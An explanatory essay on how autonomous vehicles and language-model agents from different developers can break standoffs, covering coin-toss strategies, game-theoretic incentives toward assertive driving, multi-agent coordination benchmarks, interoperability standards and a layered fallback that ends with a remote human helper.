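The 2.5 is the average of two cases. If the car that uses a ranking puts itself first, it goes at once. Otherwise it yields until the other car finishes waiting and goes in step four. If both cars use private rankings, the rankings agree only by chance. When each car ranks itself first, both go in every step, and when each ranks itself second, both wait.

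If the partner is equally likely to use any of the five methods, a car that always goes, always yields, or follows a private ranking stays stuck forever in 30% of meetings. A car that waits three steps stays stuck forever in 20%, because it fails only against another car that does the same. A car that tosses a coin never stays stuck forever.

### Why the coin takes two steps against anyone

Suppose that in some step the other car goes with probability *q*, whatever its method and whatever has happened so far. The coin lands independently of that choice. Exactly one car goes if the coin lands heads and the other car yields, or if it lands tails and the other car goes. The probability is

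½(1 − *q*) + ½*q* = ½.

The *q* cancels out, so the other car can't change the chance. The cars need two steps on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after *n* steps is 1/2ⁿ.

No strategy can guarantee an average shorter than two steps, because the other car might toss a fair coin, and by the same calculation, every strategy passes that car with probability ½ per step. A strategy can average less than two steps against some partners, but only by giving up the guarantee of two steps against all of them. A car that goes with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p* against a car that always yields and 1 − *p* against one that always goes. The smaller of these is below ½ unless *p* = ½.

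### Where the guarantee ends

The proof requires that the other car can't see the toss before it chooses. If it does see the toss, it may help by yielding as soon as the coin-tosser starts to move. But if its software treats a moving car ahead as a sign that the road is clear, it will go whenever the coin-tosser goes and wait whenever the coin-tosser waits, so they will never pass.

The guarantee also covers only two agents. When three cars want the same gap, exactly one of the three has to go, and the coin-tosser succeeds with probability

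½ × (the chance that at most one of the other two goes).

If the other two cars always yield, the chance that exactly one car goes is still ½. If they always go, it is zero, because at least two cars go however the coin lands. That matters in a place like Austin, where three companies' cars got stuck together in October 2026. Language models also handle pairs and groups differently. Sinishaw and colleagues, who tested each model only with copies of itself, found that no model consistently beat the equilibrium in both two-player and team games.

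The cars must also choose at the same time, or at least hold each choice long enough for it to take effect. Suppose a car tosses a coin once a second but must keep going or waiting for three seconds to settle who takes the gap. Against a car that always yields, it then needs three heads in a row, which takes 14 tosses on average instead of two. To avoid this delay, a car can toss less often and stop tossing once one car is visibly in the gap.

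Finally, the cars must be able to undo a failed attempt. When the coin-tosser meets a car that always goes, every failed step is a clash, and it averages one clash per meeting. That is tolerable at walking pace, but at a blind crossing, half of these meetings would end in a crash on the first attempt. A car that goes with probability 0.1 averages only 0.11 clashes against a car that always goes, but it needs an average of ten steps to get past one that always yields.

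### What the coin-tosser gives up

Against a driver who always goes, the coin-tosser always passes second, because neither car can pass until the coin lands tails and the coin-tosser yields. Going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, and each clash subtracts *c* from each driver's payoff. With one clash on average, the coin-tosser averages 1 − *c* and the stubborn driver 2 − *c*. The coin-tosser would have done better to yield at once and get 1.

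Against a coin-tosser, though, going every time is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 1, because it gets a driver 2 − *c*, while always yielding gets 1. Against a driver who always yields, going every time gets 2 whatever the value of *c*, because the two never clash. A driver who always yields is therefore the easiest to exploit, since clashes with a coin-tosser reduce a stubborn rival's payoff.

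### When every company rewards assertiveness

In an interview on WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley said that Waymo's cars used to always let the other car go first when they tied at a four-way stop. By late 2025, a Waymo that reached the stop first had become more likely to take its turn.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

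Ludwick's reason fits the table, where two drivers who always yield never pass. Some assertiveness helps everyone, and the rules let a car that arrived first go first. But Bindley also describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This evidence consists of anecdotes and a company statement, and neither report measures how often the cars now go first. It also concerns human drivers, who can adapt to a Waymo in a way that another company's software may not.

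A simple calculation shows how two companies could each make a sensible change and end up blocking each other. Suppose human drivers adapt, so that they go if a robotaxi yields and yield if it goes. A company that switches its cars from always yielding to always going then gains 1 in every meeting with a human. In a meeting with a rival's car that always goes, the switch turns a payoff of 1 into −*c*, a loss of 1 + *c*. If a fraction *r* of all meetings are with such rivals, the switch pays as long as

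*r* < 1/(2 + *c*).

With *c* = 1, assertive driving is beneficial until a third of all meetings are with assertive rivals. Even with *c* = 18, it is beneficial until such meetings reach 5%. While robotaxis are rare, each company's road tests will therefore favour assertive cars. The harm will appear only when the fleets meet often, and two once-courteous fleets whose cars used to block each other by both waiting now do so by both going.

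This problem is closely related to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Unlike in the passing game, both drivers do fairly well if both swerve. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that nobody can opt out of Chicken, since refusing to play amounts to swerving. A driver who convincingly commits to going straight wins, and each win makes later opponents more likely to swerve. A robotaxi brand could build a reputation for going straight, because other cars can recognise the brand.

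When both sides try to commit first, they may make incompatible commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this danger as a "commitment race" between AI agents or their owners. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts a similar arms race between AI assistants that differ in how well they can commit themselves, but adds that verifiable commitments may also help agents cooperate. Neither paper tests these claims experimentally, and both discuss agents with different owners.

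In *Boomerang*, an online proposal for dissolving some commitment races, each player makes a conditional commitment to swerve if the other committed first. New commitments stay tentative for a while so that the players can check them for clashes. Two robotaxi companies could similarly publish their rules for ties and promise to yield to any company that published earlier. But they would need a register that both trust, and whoever published first would still have an advantage. If each car instead used its own clock to judge who committed first, the promise would be as unreliable in near ties as "first to arrive goes first".

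### Tests that mix differently built agents

The DivvyBench experiments are the most direct test of mixed methods. Two language-model agents must divide eight targets between them, and Yuan and colleagues gave the two agents different reasoning methods. The table shows how often each pair cleared all the targets in the splitting task.

| First agent's method | With its own copy | With an agent that takes the most useful action | With an agent that predicts its partner |
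|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 40.7% | 97.3% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 63.3% | 92.0% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 60.0% | 84.7% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

Yuan and colleagues tested ten mixed pairs that didn't include Theory of Scene, some of them with two more elaborate prediction methods. All ten pairs did better than either member did when paired with a copy of itself, although in three cases the difference was small enough to be chance. Prediction probably works better in mixed pairs because the partner isn't predicting back.

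Success depended heavily on which agent had which role. The pair that combined "most useful action" with "predict the partner" succeeded 97.3% of the time with the roles one way round and 74.0% with them reversed. The public labels, Leader and Follower, may suggest who should take the first target, and a predictor can use that hint better in one role than in the other. Two companies whose agents meet at random can't choose the better assignment of roles.

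Pairs with only one agent using Theory of Scene completed every splitting run, whichever partner that agent had. But with the partner that took the most useful action, the pair wasted 36% of its steps, compared with 15% when both agents used the method. One careful agent can therefore be enough for a pair to finish, though the pair may take longer. All these agents ran the same underlying model with different instructions and had public roles, so these runs did not test independently trained agents.

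Teams made up of different models have done worse at tasks that require joint action. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of three agents in a survival game where they had to mine, build and fight together. The agents could send messages. Some tasks required several agents to act on one target in the same step, and others gave one agent a short time to finish what another had started.

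All six mixed teams earned a smaller share of the available coordination reward than their members averaged in teams of copies. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, which is large given that even the best team of copies earned only 17.5% at this difficulty. Five of the six did better at tasks that needed no coordination. Roles also mattered. One team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, compared with an average of 11.9% for the teams of copies.

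These results fit the earlier experiments, where differences between agents helped them split and made it harder for them to match. Tessera and colleagues call their mixed-team results initial evidence because the results come from six teams in a single game.

In other tests, reported in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), one Grok 3 Mini agent joined a team of o4-mini agents to play Hanabi. The mixed teams scored between the all-Grok teams, which averaged 14.9 points, and the all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3. They did much better than the self-play agents from different training runs, which could hardly play together at all. Language models may have an advantage because they can fall back on the same written advice about the game instead of a private code.

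In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two agents each received half the information needed to solve a puzzle and exchanged messages until one proposed an answer. GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These pairs all scored between 0.71 and 0.76 out of 1, well above nano's own 0.35 but below the stronger partners' 0.80 to 0.93.

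In conversations between copies, agents stated facts that neither had been given, failed to ask for what they lacked, never combined the two halves of the puzzle, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling the agents to avoid all four errors recovered about 38% of the loss. The puzzles were not standoffs, but the results suggest that two agents who share a language may still not ask each other the right question, such as "are you waiting for me?"

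A weak partner can also break a convention such as taking turns. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in every combination. In a game where the players have to choose the same option but prefer different ones, pairs that included the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, stopped taking turns altogether.

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork, which studies how an agent can work with unfamiliar teammates, prepare agents by having them practise with many partners. Hammond and colleagues measured how the number of practice partners affects scores in Hanabi. Agents that had practised with one SAD partner averaged 8.15 points with unfamiliar SAD partners. Those with six practice partners averaged 13.09, and those with eleven averaged 14.69. Most of the gain came from the increase from one partner to six, but all these partners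 were trained with the same method.

Few experiments have paired differently built agents, and most of those measured how well the agents work together rather than whether they choose different actions in a standoff. None tested robots or cars from two companies meeting at a gap that only one can pass through at a time.

### How little do strangers have to share?

Two cars that toss coins share nothing, and they pass in two steps on average. Anything the companies agree on should improve on that.

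| Shared element | What both cars need | Result when it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a coin in each car | A private source of random numbers | Two steps on average | Clashes, and groups of three |
| Public tie-break rule | The rule and a similar view of the scene | One step | Near ties and private thresholds |
| Visible identity number | Readable numbers, and agreement on whether high or low goes first | One step | The same car always wins |
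| Vehicle-to-vehicle signal | A radio, a message format and a rule for answering | One exchange of messages | Cars without the radio |
| Full standard | All of the above, and often a common controller | One decision | Needs every company to join |

Of these methods, only the coin needs less advance agreement than an identity number. The labels A0 and A1 in DivvyBench and the seat numbers in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's benchmark worked well because the agents shared their instructions. Developers who are strangers would first have to agree on one thing, whether the lower or the higher number goes first.

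They don't all have to make the same choice for the rule to be useful, as long as their cars fall back on a coin. Suppose two cars apply their rules in the first step and toss coins from then on. If the rules agree with probability *m*, the average number of steps is

*m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × 3 = 3 − 2*m*.

The 3 is the failed first step plus an average of two more steps of coin flipping. If 90% of cars follow "lower plate first" and the rest follow "higher plate first", two random cars agree 82% of the time and need 1.36 steps on average. If the cars are divided evenly between the two rules, they need 2, the same as with coins alone. In the worst case, when the rules never agree, they need 3. Trying a rule first adds at most one step to the average, and it saves time when the rule works more than half the time.

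Vehicle-to-vehicle signals give cars more information but don't necessarily settle which one goes first. In the basic safety message, a standard radio message for cars in the United States, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second. Two cars using it could agree much more closely on which reached the gap first. They would still need rules for ties and for what to do if both offer to wait.

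### The case for standards and against relying on them

VDA 5050 is a German industry standard that lets one control system direct mobile robots from different manufacturers. The control system sends each robot a route and releases only the part that the robot may drive now. If two robots are heading for the same corridor, it can release the corridor to one and hold the other back, without the robots negotiating. The standard sets the format of the orders, but the control system decides who goes first, so the standard works best where one owner runs the whole site. Open-RMF, which links fleets that keep their own managers, likewise needs an integrator to install the judge that settles conflicts between fleets.

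Messaging protocols for software agents settle even less. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent find out what another can do and send it a task. Two agents that want to edit the same file can use it to talk, but it has no general rule for which should give way. Developers have to supply one or leave the decision to whatever system stores the file.

The case for standards is still strong. A full standard can settle a meeting in one step without any clashes, which is why aircraft use one instead of tossing coins. It can share the waiting fairly by having agents keep a common record of whose turn it is. It can also handle three or more agents, where tossing coins isn't guaranteed to work. Inspectors can test each company's cars against a public standard, whereas nobody outside a company can check its private ranking.

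One argument against relying on standards is that some vehicles won't follow them. If 70% of vehicles follow a standard, both cars follow it in only 49% of two-car meetings, and all three do in 34% of three-car meetings. Even at 90%, about one in five two-car meetings includes a car that doesn't. Radios also fail, and companies update their software at different times. A car that gets no answer can't tell whether the other has no radio, has a broken one, or is also waiting for a message. If its software makes it wait for a reply, the cars can deadlock in a way they couldn't without the standard.

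Standards also don't stop a company from exaggerating its cars' urgency. A vehicle therefore needs a fallback for when there is no standard, the standard doesn't cover the situation, or someone abuses it. That fallback has to work even if the other vehicle isn't programmed to recognize it.

### A layered fallback

A car can combine the remedies by trying the quickest first and moving on when one fails:

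1. Public rule. Apply the traffic code or local custom once. If it ranks the car first, the car moves forward at walking pace, and it stops if the other car does the same.
2. Random retry. Toss a fair coin up to four times, holding each choice for four seconds.
3. Retreat. Back up to the last passing place, wait a random time of up to 20 seconds, and come back unless the other car is in the gap.
4. Human. If the car is still stuck after 60 seconds, ask a remote helper.

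In this example, cars A and B meet on a street with room for one car between the parked ones. Under the public rule, the first car to reach the gap goes first. The cars arrive 0.1 seconds apart, and each measures itself as the earlier one. Both run the full procedure and are unlucky.

| Time | Layer | Car A | Car B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | Public rule | Goes | Goes | Both stop and back up |
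| 4–8 s | First toss | Tails, yields | Tails, yields | Both wait |
| 8–12 s | Second toss | Heads, goes | Heads, goes | Both stop and back up |
| 12–16 s | Third toss | Tails, yields | Tails, yields | Both wait |
| 16–20 s | Fourth toss | Heads, goes | Heads, goes | Both stop and back up |
| 20–25 s | Retreat | Reverses, draws a wait of 14 s | Reverses, draws a wait of 6 s | The gap is clear |
| 31 s | Retreat | Still waiting | Sets off | B drives through and A follows |

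Few meetings would last this long. With the measurement errors assumed earlier, cars that arrive 0.1 seconds apart disagree about the order 27% of the time. Four tosses all fail in 1 case in 16. If each car needs half a second to notice the other moving, the cars return at the same moment about 5% of the time after random waits of up to 20 seconds. Multiplying these rates shows that about 1 near tie in 1,200 would reach a human. If the cars asked for help as soon as the rule failed, 270 near ties in every 1,000 would need a human instead of about one. A shortage of staff left Waymos stranded in the San Francisco power cut.

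Only one of the two cars has to run the procedure. If the other car always yields, the first gets through under the public rule or the first time its coin lands heads. If the other car always goes, the first gets through after it, backing up to let it pass if necessary. A company that knows this can exploit it by never letting its cars back down, but they gain only the chance to go first, and the car running the procedure still gets through. If the other car has broken down, neither the rule nor the coin can resolve the standoff, so the 60-second limit brings in a human without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

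The right layers depend on the situation. At a blind crossing, where a clash could injure someone, the car should skip the coin and retreat if the rule fails. If three cars meet and two won't give way, the third car's retreat clears some space but doesn't separate the other two, so it should call for help sooner. The companies could give their remote helpers each other's phone numbers or an extra tie-break, such as "the lower number plate goes first", so that two helpers don't both decide to wait.
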